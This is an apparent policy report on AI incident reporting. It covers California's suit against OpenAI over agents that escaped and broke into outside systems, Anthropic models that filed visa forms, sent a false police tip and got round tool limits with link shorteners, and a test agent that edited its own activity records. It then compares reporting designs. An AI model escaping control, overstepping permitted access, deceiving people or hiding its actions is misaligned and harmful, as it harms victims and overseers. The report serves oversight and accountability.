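- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
- OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they interfere with rights shared by a community or many people.

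Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped.

The court could order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which would matter more than the fines unless the court counted a very large number of violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI.

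The nuisance claim could take years. California cities and counties sued lead paint makers on the same theory in a case that began in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, which supports OpenAI's point about the industry but does less to answer the claim that it misled the public about its own safeguards. OpenAI also points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, and notified the affected organisations.

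Other attorneys general had moved sooner but less forcefully. In August Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by his office, says the company had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI was actually testing it internally, and even a brief official report could have prevented the mistake.

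### Washington learns from the news

Public accounts do not name any federal agency that OpenAI told before its announcement. In September the company said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world and that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters.

The White House met OpenAI and other developers on 4 August, but to discuss its voluntary framework for testing models before release. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas and the federal guidance on control incidents came only in October.

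The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would require reports of any loss of control, went to a House committee two days after OpenAI's announcement. But its sponsors had spent seven weeks revising it, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. By serious incidents it means conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

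This definition would probably cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare. It would be less likely to cover Anthropic's visa applications, because the model filled in a public form without breaking through any security. An agent that escaped and did nothing else might not count either, unless officials interpreted "could" broadly. News reports also describe a duty to monitor, but they don't make clear whether developers would have to report everything the monitoring found. If not, the state would learn no more than it does now.

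The request could also help OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), technology executive Darren Kimura points out that smaller competitors may struggle to absorb the costs. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delays. The possible commercial benefit is a good reason to examine the details and to keep the reporting duty separate from the more expensive security rules, since sending a short report costs little.

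### Would Wiener's first bill have caught it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft, meaning SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed.

SB 1047's final version would have made developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested, which describes the break-in well. The bill did not require that anyone be injured or that the model deceive anyone. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that, much as they could dispute SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk". Wiener is probably right that his first bill would have made a report to the state more likely, but it would not have guaranteed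 one.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on incident reporting on 18 September, after Bonta announced his investigation but before his subpoena. The brief recommends seven changes to state and EU rules. The right-hand column applies each one to the Hugging Face case.

| Recommendation | What might have been different |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials might have heard about earlier escapes before July |
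| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers would have less room to argue that a test is exempt |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | An inquiry like METR's would not have depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible | Hugging Face might have known this when it published its notice |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could expect to find the agents' records |
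| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI might have told officials more, but Bonta might have had less scope to sue |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would not have had to rely on OpenAI's own account |

The first recommendation could have done the most good. The agents had already escaped by July, so a rule that covered only completed break-ins would have produced a report after the damage was done. The sixth is the hardest to reconcile with California's next step, when Bonta sued over an incident that OpenAI had disclosed itself. Companies that saw this will want firm legal protection before they volunteer a near miss.

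None of the seven recommendations names a government body to receive incident reports. GovAI evidently considers the rules more urgent than the choice of body, and the Hugging Face case mostly supports this view.

### Would another receiver have done better?

If SB 53 had sent reports to the attorney general, as its July 2025 draft did, but had kept the final definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI probably still would not have had to report the break-in. Bonta would have had to start from public information and whatever the company chose to tell him. An AI safety institute or a new agency would not have received a report either.

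Suppose the law had covered any loss of control and reports still went to Cal OES. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due by 5 August, eight weeks before Bonta's subpoena. Cal OES could have passed the report to him, but it could not have demanded the agents' records itself. It might also have received 80 or more such reports from OpenAI alone, probably more than its small team could follow up.

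The threshold therefore decided whether California received a report, but after that each body's powers mattered more. Cal OES has almost no powers to investigate and has taken no visible action. Bonta has strong general powers and used them without a report. The AI Office had a notice and, from August, strong powers, but it had sent its first formal requests by 9 October, only about the time of Bonta's subpoena. The early notice may have helped its staff prepare better questions, but outsiders cannot tell.

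Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, it failed in the most informative case of its first year, and sending the reports to a better government body would not have changed this. OpenAI did message Brussels promptly, but it had little chance of keeping the break-in secret, because Hugging Face is an unusually capable victim that noticed the intrusion and published a notice within days. The message is therefore weak evidence of what a company would tell any government body if it thought that nobody else knew.

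## Which AI incidents reach no one?

Some victims of AI incidents never notice them, unlike Hugging Face, which noticed the intruders in its systems. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications with the State Department and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither event did much harm, and probably no law required the company to tell anyone. Other incidents reach no government body because no regulator covers the activity, the developer is too small to fall under the frontier laws, the model was only being tested, or the victim has nowhere to report it.

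### The visa forms and the murder tip

Anthropic described the cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, but said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

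The public knows the details of the visa applications because a State Department official talked to reporters. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, all through the department's public form, and that Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The applications were incomplete, so the department processed none of them. If they had been complete, a real person could have been refused a visa without knowing it, and the American form asks whether the applicant has ever been refused one.

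At 11.27 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system treated the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators.

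Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip, but 72 of those days had passed before it found the tip, so a reporting deadline would have affected only the last nine. If the tip had been reportable under California's and New York's rules, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit.

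### Was anyone owed a report?

Probably not, at least under the laws that deal with AI and computer incidents.

| Rule | Why it probably required no report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer |
| New York's and Illinois's frontier laws | They take effect in January 2027, with essentially California's definition |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | No serious harm, and no serious cybersecurity breach |
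| One-hour reporting rule for US federal agencies | It binds the agency, not Anthropic, and the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems |
| State data breach laws | No sign that the models took personal data |
| White House accord on AI | The companies' commitments are only "morally binding" |

California's rule on deception may require a report when a model hides its behaviour from Anthropic's engineers and the risk is grave enough, but not when a model lies to detectives. The choice is understandable because lawmakers were worried about developers losing control of their models, but it leaves out the people a model is most likely to mislead.

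Criminal law doesn't help much either. Knowingly lying to the police or on a visa form may be a crime, but those offences usually depend on what the person knew or intended, and they don't require anyone to confess.

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure, which it called "not optional". Curi and her colleagues point out that the Force did not say in its statement what would happen to a company that stayed silent. The demand came after Anthropic's disclosure, so it could not have created a duty to report these cases.

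### Why reports go missing

The reporting rules did not cover the visa forms or the tip because the harm was too small. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the state laws' test. The EU's test has a similar weakness for purely digital damage. Bastians and Herbosch discuss the Hugging Face break-in in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, where they write that "property" appears to mean physical objects, so a hack that breaks nothing physical may not count as serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but they are not binding.

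A threshold based on harm makes sense if the receiving body's job is to punish, but it works badly if the aim is to learn from incidents. The police tip did no damage because a spam filter stopped it, and another police force may have a worse filter.

Some activities have no regulator. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot that had encouraged him. His widow told a newspaper, and press reports identified the chatbot as a character on the app Chai. If a medical device had contributed to his death, its maker would have had to tell a regulator, but no agency oversaw companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act has not fully closed this gap, because its list of high-risk purposes does not include companionship.

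The same chatbot would also have fallen outside the laws on frontier models. It reportedly ran on an adapted version of GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download. Training GPT-J took roughly 1.5 × 10²² computing operations, several hundred times less than the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk and several thousand times less than California's. The harm depended on a lonely man's trust in the chatbot and had very little to do with the model's size.

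Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue in an October 2026 memo that computing power is a poor guide to the risk of AI agents. By early 2026, they write, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to run in unconstrained environments. Developers cannot see what a model does once someone has downloaded it, so a reporting duty that binds only developers produces no reports about these models. The Toronto computer worm they cite was a research demonstration, and no such worm is yet known to have caused a real incident. But the Belgian case shows that small, open models can already be involved in serious harm.

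The memo makes two further points about the value of a report. First, training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. The agent that edited its own GitHub activity during the British institute's test in July is a fair example. Second, New York's law gives some people a reason not to report. Matias and Zhang would make reporting cheaper and require reporters and investigators to disclose conflicts of interest. Cheaper reporting should help small businesses and victims most, since large developers already employ lawyers who can fill in a form.

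Incidents during testing are another gap, because lawmakers mostly had products in mind. On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations. Fortune (2026) describes one in which a software package that Claude put online reached 15 real systems within about an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before concluding that the company was not part of the exercise.

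An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests with Anthropic. California's law requires the developer to report, so a testing firm that noticed an escape first would not have to report it. The British institute would not have had to report its own test to California either, although its agents affected real people and organisations.

The victims couldn't have reported these cases because, according to Fortune, none of the three organisations had detected the break-in before Anthropic contacted them. At the end of July, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. A small American company that does notice an intruder can tell the FBI or CISA, but it usually doesn't have to unless the intruder took personal data or the company works in a regulated sector. Other kinds of harm are even harder for victims to notice. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect harm that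 is spread thinly over many people, so officials depend entirely on those people to report it. But someone rejected by a recruitment system rarely knows that it was biased, or even that a computer made the decision.

### Britain's missing picture

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the UK's technology ministry had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* explains that some regulators would collect some reports but were unlikely to capture new kinds of harm from the most capable models. It lists incidents the ministry would miss, including misuse by people making weapons or propaganda, dangerous advice from AI companions and therapists, and failures in the government's own services. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, so ministers could often learn of a failure only from news reports.

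Government services are a particularly awkward case because the body that should receive complaints about a system may also have built it. In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model it had built to set school-leaving grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days. Students could see their grades and protest, but a benefits claimant who loses a payment because of a similar error may never meet anyone else in the same position.

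Shaffer Shane proposed that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, which would need nobody else's cooperation. The government would then ask regulators where the worst gaps are and build a ministry team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

Britain has done a good deal about AI risk since then, mostly on testing and cybersecurity. The AI institute has widened its work on security, a cybersecurity bill introduced in 2025 extends incident reporting to data centres and IT contractors, and in October 2026 ministers announced new measures for responding to AI threats. None of these appears to create a general duty to report AI incidents. The bill would help if an AI agent broke into a data centre, but it wouldn't help a student given the wrong grade or the family of a chatbot's user.

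### No recipient, or no response?

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an incident had no recipient or a recipient ignored it, but the two problems need different remedies. If no body has the mandate to receive reports, a legislature has to assign it. If a body has the report and does nothing, it needs staff, powers or a deadline for answering rather than a new mandate. The FAA, for instance, already had the data about helicopters near Washington's airport before the 2025 collision, so it didn't need a new reporting channel.

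Governments have found it easier to create bodies than to make them useful. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and judged most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in verification and accountability.

To tell the two problems apart, the public needs a record of what officials received and another of what they did about it. Older industries have both. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publish reports they receive, though a published report does not prove that anyone acted on it. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its recommendations with the status of the reply, such as "Open—Unacceptable Response". In England and Wales, a coroner who thinks a danger could kill again must write to whoever could remove it. The recipient has 56 days to answer, and the judiciary publishes the letters and usually the replies.

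Coroners have already used this procedure for harm involving algorithms. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after social media services had shown her large amounts of material about self-harm. The public could read the coroner's concerns, but he did not send them to the government and companies including Meta and Pinterest until 2022, five years after her death.

AI-specific schemes publish much less. California's first annual summary is due in January 2027 and New York's in 2028, and both will be anonymised. The European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The most accessible public lists come from outside these schemes. The nonprofit-run AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD builds its monitor from news coverage. The monitor's entry on Claude's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security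 Tests* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor can show that journalists heard of an incident, but not whether any government did.

News coverage also introduces mistakes. The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations that Anthropic's models had affected, probably because Anthropic had said that it briefed the White House. A public register could settle such points with a short entry, but its compilers would need a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and the visa forms could reasonably count as one or 20.

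### A default receiver or wider duties?

Legislators could close the gaps by widening reporting duties, as California's officials recommended in November, or by naming a default receiver to take any AI incident report that no law assigns to another body. The default receiver would give each reporter a receipt, look for a body with the right mandate, refer the report to it and record its response. If no such body existed, the default receiver would keep the report and tell the legislature what kind of case no body covers.

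The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing Washington has to a general recipient for AI incident reports, because its demand for reports covers every AI company and any incident involving their models. But it serves companies rather than victims, and by early December it had published no instructions for reporting.

| Case | With a default receiver alone | With wider duties alone |
|---|---|---|
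| Visa forms and murder tip | Anthropic could have reported to one address, but only if it chose to | Anthropic would have had to report, after discovery |
| Belgian man's death | His widow could have reported it | The app's maker would have had to report, if the law covered companion chatbots |
| Harm from a downloaded model | A victim could report it | Little help, because the developer cannot see the harm |
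| Break-in at a company that Anthropic could not reach | Officials could have helped to find the company | Little help, unless the duty included warning victims |

A default receiver suits incidents that lawmakers have not foreseen, and many AI incidents are of this kind. It is also cheap to start. If it received 10,000 reports a year and took 15 minutes to sort each one, sorting would take 2,500 hours, the work of fewer than two full-time staff. If 1% of the reports needed two weeks of technical investigation, it would need about four or five more people, who would cost much more to employ.

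The serious objection to a default receiver is that other agencies could use it to get rid of difficult cases. An official who does not want to handle a complaint about a chatbot could send it to the default receiver, which would have no power over the company. The law could discourage this by requiring agencies to give written reasons when they decline a referral, and by requiring publication of how often each agency declines. A default receiver also hears mostly from conscientious companies. The police publicly rebuked Anthropic for a disclosure that a less careful company could not have made.

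Wider reporting duties reduce that unfairness because they also apply to careless organizations. But if every business that used an AI agent had to report every minor mistake, the receiving body would get more reports of misdirected emails than it could handle. It would be reasonable to require developers of the most capable models to report whenever a model acts on an outside system without permission, even if nobody is harmed. For everyone else, a duty to report serious harm, with an easy way to report other incidents voluntarily, would probably produce as many reports as officials could read.

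Neither remedy would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the murder tip. For that, the law would have to make large developers search their own records, which is feasible but not simple. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and missed a break-in from January, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then ran an automated scan of 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other case as severe, and the visa forms and the murder tip were not discovered until late September. A smaller developer could not afford a search on that scale, so a rule might require regular searches only for actions that reach outside systems, and let the receiving body request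 a wider search when another company reports something new.

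## One door or many?

Several government bodies may have a claim to reports of the same AI incident, and legislators can deal with the overlap in three ways. They can create a single door, which is one intake office that receives every report and routes it. They can leave companies to report separately to each body with a claim. Or they can set up a federation, in which people report to the body they already know and all the bodies use the same form.

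Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's appointment records. With a single door, the clinic makes one call, and an officer at the intake office decides which agencies need to know and forwards the report. Under parallel reporting, the clinic's lawyer works out which agencies to tell and fills in each one's form, and each agency opens its own file, perhaps without knowing about the others. In a federation, the clinic tells its usual regulator, which handles the case and copies the standard answers into a shared database. The main difference is whether the intake officer, the lawyer or the regulator has to classify the incident.

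Most companies in the United States and the EU now report to several government bodies in parallel. This arrangement, which nobody designed for AI, exists because each law names its own recipient.

### The National Response Center

An American company that spills oil or chemicals has one number to call, that of the National Response Center. The Coast Guard staffs the centre 24 hours a day (EPA, *National Response Center*). Its officers take reports of oil, chemical, radiological and biological releases from anywhere in the country, along with railroad incidents and security breaches in US waters. They receive more than 30,000 notifications a year, according to the National Response Team (2020), the committee of federal agencies that plans for spills.

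The caller doesn't need much expertise. For oil, the test is whether the spill leaves a visible sheen, according to FEMA's *National Response Center (NRC)*. The officer on duty writes down what escaped, how much, from where and who is responsible, then sends the report to an on-scene coordinator, a government official already assigned to that area. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads the response inland and the Coast Guard on the coast.

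Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and communications* (2011), the state's emergency response commission also receives the report, as does any federal agency that has a written agreement with the centre. Native American tribes can sign similar agreements. The coordinator then finds out what the company and local responders are doing and decides how much federal help they need, according to the EPA's archived *National Response System Flowchart*.

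It is hard to say how well the routing works, because the government counts the calls but apparently publishes no figures on how often a report goes to the wrong coordinator or arrives too late. Individual cases are only suggestive. When a freight train carrying vinyl chloride derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, shortly before 9 pm on 3 February 2023, EPA staff were on site by about two in the morning. In 2010, a pipeline leaked oil into a Michigan creek for more than 17 hours before its operator realised, so the centre had no report to route during that time.

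The centre also has an easier job than an AI intake office would. Its officers need only a map to find the right coordinator. An AI agent's failure may have no useful location, and the right recipient depends on a cause that nobody yet knows. OpenAI's email about Medicare described a security vulnerability and went to a cybersecurity team, and an intake officer might well have sent it to the same place.

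Written rules for sorting incidents would help, but they are difficult to get right. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. They escalated five, flagged two for information sharing and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The proportions don't mean much, because the team tested its own rules on only ten cases.

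Incidents that look minor one at a time can be serious together. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image alone scored low on severity, and the problem met the criteria only because one of them groups incidents that share a cause. An officer who read the complaints separately could have closed every one. The EU's financial resilience law already requires banks to combine IT incidents with the same cause, and an AI intake office would need to check its earlier reports for a shared cause before discarding a new one.

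### Europe's plan for a single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports of digital incidents, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would file one notification, and the portal would forward it to the national authorities that each law names. The proposal belongs to the same simplification package as the regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, but it is a separate law and is still under negotiation. The triggers and deadlines for reports under the EU's main cybersecurity law would stay the same, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The proposal would change only one deadline, giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*.

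The Commission estimated that the portal would cost €6 million to build, plus €500,000 for each law added later, and would need eight staff to maintain it. The Commission's presentation to national officials, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), allowed 18 months for the work after the law takes effect, or 24 if the portal is not ready.

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to a single EU portal for incident reports. Their paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), argues that national cybersecurity teams help victims as well as collect reports, and that victims have learned to trust them over many years. In the six governments' view, an EU portal would save most companies little, because they operate in only one country or a few. It would also put details of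 the weaknesses of organisations in 27 countries in one place, where an attacker could steal them all. The governments wanted a website that would tell companies where to report and collect nothing itself.

The Commission's answer to the worry about theft was that its engineers could build the portal without central storage. That would help protect AI incident reports, but an office that keeps no records cannot notice that 12 failures in six industries all involve the same model. The office could instead keep only the model's name and version, the date and the type of failure, and leave the sensitive details with the authority handling the case.

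By June the governments were moving towards national entry points, and Estonia had suggested building common open-source software for them, Pisonero Hernández writes in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its position on 21 October. Under that position, each of the 27 member states would have its own entry point, with an EU information point alongside, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had also agreed a position.

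The Commission's planned portal does not include AI incidents so far. It would cover the EU's laws on cybersecurity, personal data, financial IT, critical services and digital identity, according to Slaughter and May. The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May lists the same five laws for common definitions and deadlines. The AI Act is on neither list, although DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, asked for its inclusion in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). The May draft would allow other EU laws to use the national entry points, so legislators could add the AI Act later. Until they do, a company whose AI agent leaks personal data could report the leak through the new entry point but would have to report the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

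Another EU portal gives companies one place to report but leaves them to do the routing, which a single door is supposed to do for them. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have used an ENISA platform to report serious security problems under the Cyber Resilience Act. They have to choose which national team receives the report from a drop-down list, which ENISA published only a week before the platform opened. cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an unofficial guide, notes ENISA's warning that a report sent to the wrong team may be invalid and that the deadline keeps running in the meantime.

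### A hub at NIST, or a shared form

Two American proposals from 2024 show the difference between a single door and a federation. In *Message Incoming* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues propose a voluntary national hub, probably at the standards institute NIST. They favor NIST because it works closely with companies without regulating them, much as NASA does for the FAA, and because it already runs a database of software vulnerabilities. They considered the cybersecurity agency CISA, but doubted it had the expertise to handle algorithmic discrimination or weapons risks.

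The hub would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public, and reporters could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get early access to reports from others. The proposal puts the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

NIST looked more neutral in June 2024 than it does now that the White House plans to take over senior officials from its AI testing centre. The proposal also lets staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retaliation against companies that report voluntarily. This protection is much weaker than what pilots are promised when they report to NASA. A company under investigation by the Commission, as OpenAI and Anthropic now are, would probably not rely on it.

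In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a federated reporting system without naming a body to host it. Reports would go to an independent outside body, which could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. One authority would set the minimum contents of a report, and each receiving body could add its own questions. The scheme is "hybrid" because it combines mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. A separate board would investigate the most serious cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for crashes.

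Dixon and Frase want a common standard because American states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, and nobody could add up the results to find national trends. This is a good argument for a shared form, but without a named host it isn't clear who would write it. The EU has at least shown that governments can agree on one. On 26 May 2026 a group of national authorities, the Commission and ENISA adopted common templates for reports under the EU's main cybersecurity law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting* (2026).

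Aviation offers some evidence that several reporting channels can feed one useful database. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had also filed. Bird strikes are much easier to recognise than AI incidents, though, because it can be unclear whether a model contributed to an incident.

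### One agent failure, seven recipients

In this invented example, a hospital group runs hospitals in an American state and an EU country. The hospitals use an AI agent inside a medication system that counts as a medical device. Staff ask the agent to remove duplicate entries. It also changes some patients' doses and copies the files of 2,000 patients in each country to an outside server. One patient in each country dies.

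The table shows what the hospitals would have to report in parallel. It assumes that CISA's rule is in force as drafted, and that the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, which will not happen before August 2028.

| Recipient | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | 72 hours | CISA's online form |
| Food and Drug Administration | 10 working days | Its device report form |
| Federal health department's civil rights office | 60 days | Its online form for health data breaches |
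| State attorney general | Depends on the state | The state's own |
| EU country's cybersecurity team | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72 hours, full report in a month | National form, perhaps based on the common template |
| EU country's data protection authority | 72 hours | The authority's own |
| EU country's medical device regulator | As national rules require, and "immediately" under the AI Act | National form |

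The hospitals would also have to tell the patients and the system's maker, and the maker would have to file its own reports with regulators. If the agent ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to consider whether the deaths counted as a loss of control under state law.

With a single door on each side of the Atlantic, the list would shrink.

| Recipient | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|
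| US intake office | First notice in 72 hours, with details of the death and the data breach to follow | One core form, with extra questions on the device and the data |
| EU country's entry point | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72 hours, full report in a month | One core form, with the same extra questions |

Seven forms become two, but the hospitals still have to meet almost the same deadlines. For this reason, Slaughter and May doubts that the Commission's portal would let companies report only once, since they might have to return several times to add what each law requires. CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, prefers national entry points but accepts that they would not make the deadlines consistent either. The Council's current plan would also give the hospitals only part of the benefit, because it covers reports to the cybersecurity team and the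 data protection authority but not those under device law and the AI Act. In a federation, the group would still send seven reports, but it could write their core content once.

A single door also changes how reports get lost. Suppose a hospital that rarely files such reports has a 90% chance of getting each of the four American ones to the right place. The chance that all four arrive is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Now suppose the hospital instead sends one report to an experienced intake office that gets each referral right 98% of the time. If there is a 5% chance that the report never reaches anyone there, perhaps because of a full inbox, the chance that all four agencies receive it is 0.95 × 0.98⁴, or about 88%.

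With these invented numbers, a single door makes it much more likely that every agency hears about the incident, but it also increases the chance that no agency does, from one in 10,000 to about one in 20. A receipt would remove most of this risk, because a hospital that had not received one by the next morning would know to call again.

### What makes a referral succeed

A referral needs four things, including the receipt and a recipient named in advance. The spill centre's officers don't have to work out whom to call, because they have a list of the coordinators for each area. An AI intake office would need a similar list that matched each kind of incident to an office and a phone number that someone answers at night. Australia had no such list in September 2026, when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

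Referrals also need a deadline. Other federal agencies, for example, will have 24 hours to pass cyber incident reports to CISA. The AI laws in California and New York let the receiving offices refer incident reports but set no time limit, so an official could put a report aside for a month without breaking a rule.

The intake office and the recipient should both acknowledge the report. The recipient should also give a case number and say whether it accepts the case, because receiving a report doesn't mean agreeing to handle it. The Commission's plan would have let national authorities keep assigning case numbers and helping victims directly. If the recipient declines, the intake office can try another body or, if no body has the mandate, tell the legislature, as the default receiver would.

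The last condition, authority to pass on secrets, hardly matters for a diesel spill, but an AI report may contain trade secrets, patients' records or instructions for doing something dangerous. The law has to let the intake office share this information, bind the recipient to the same confidentiality, and say whether the recipient may use the report against the company that sent it. Even then, the officer who answers the phone should not have access to everything. If a developer calls about a model's knowledge of weapons, the officer should take a name and number and hand the call to someone with a security clearance.

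A legislature could check all this cheaply by having an auditor send the intake office an invented report several times a year and time how long each one takes to reach someone who can act on it.

### Where the public will report

Most people with a complaint never contact a government body. In the European consumer poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of those who reported a product problem told the seller and only 10% told a government agency. This makes sense, because the seller can refund them. The poll was about products in general and does not count people who told nobody, but there is little reason to think someone misled by a chatbot would behave very differently. They would probably complain to the company that runs the app, if they complained at all.

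The companies therefore hold most of the public's reports. If 1,000 people complained in the same proportions, about 100 would tell an agency and 810 would tell the seller. If the law made sellers pass on even a quarter of those complaints, the government would receive about 200 reports that way, twice as many as it got directly from people. American product safety law already generally gives manufacturers, distributors and retailers 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect. Legislators could give companies that offer chatbots and AI agents a similar duty to report serious harm.

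Companies would be tempted to pass on only the complaints that did not embarrass them, so the public also needs a way to report directly. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify others. Getting people to the form is difficult, but a company could link to it where its customers already complain, such as in the chat window.

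The form should ask what happened and who got hurt. Hardly anyone would know which version of which model they had used, and the company could supply that later. Dixon and Frase recommend involving the groups that biased systems harm most when designing a reporting system for the public. Those people could say early on whether they would trust the body running the form, and whether they could fill it in on a phone in their own language.
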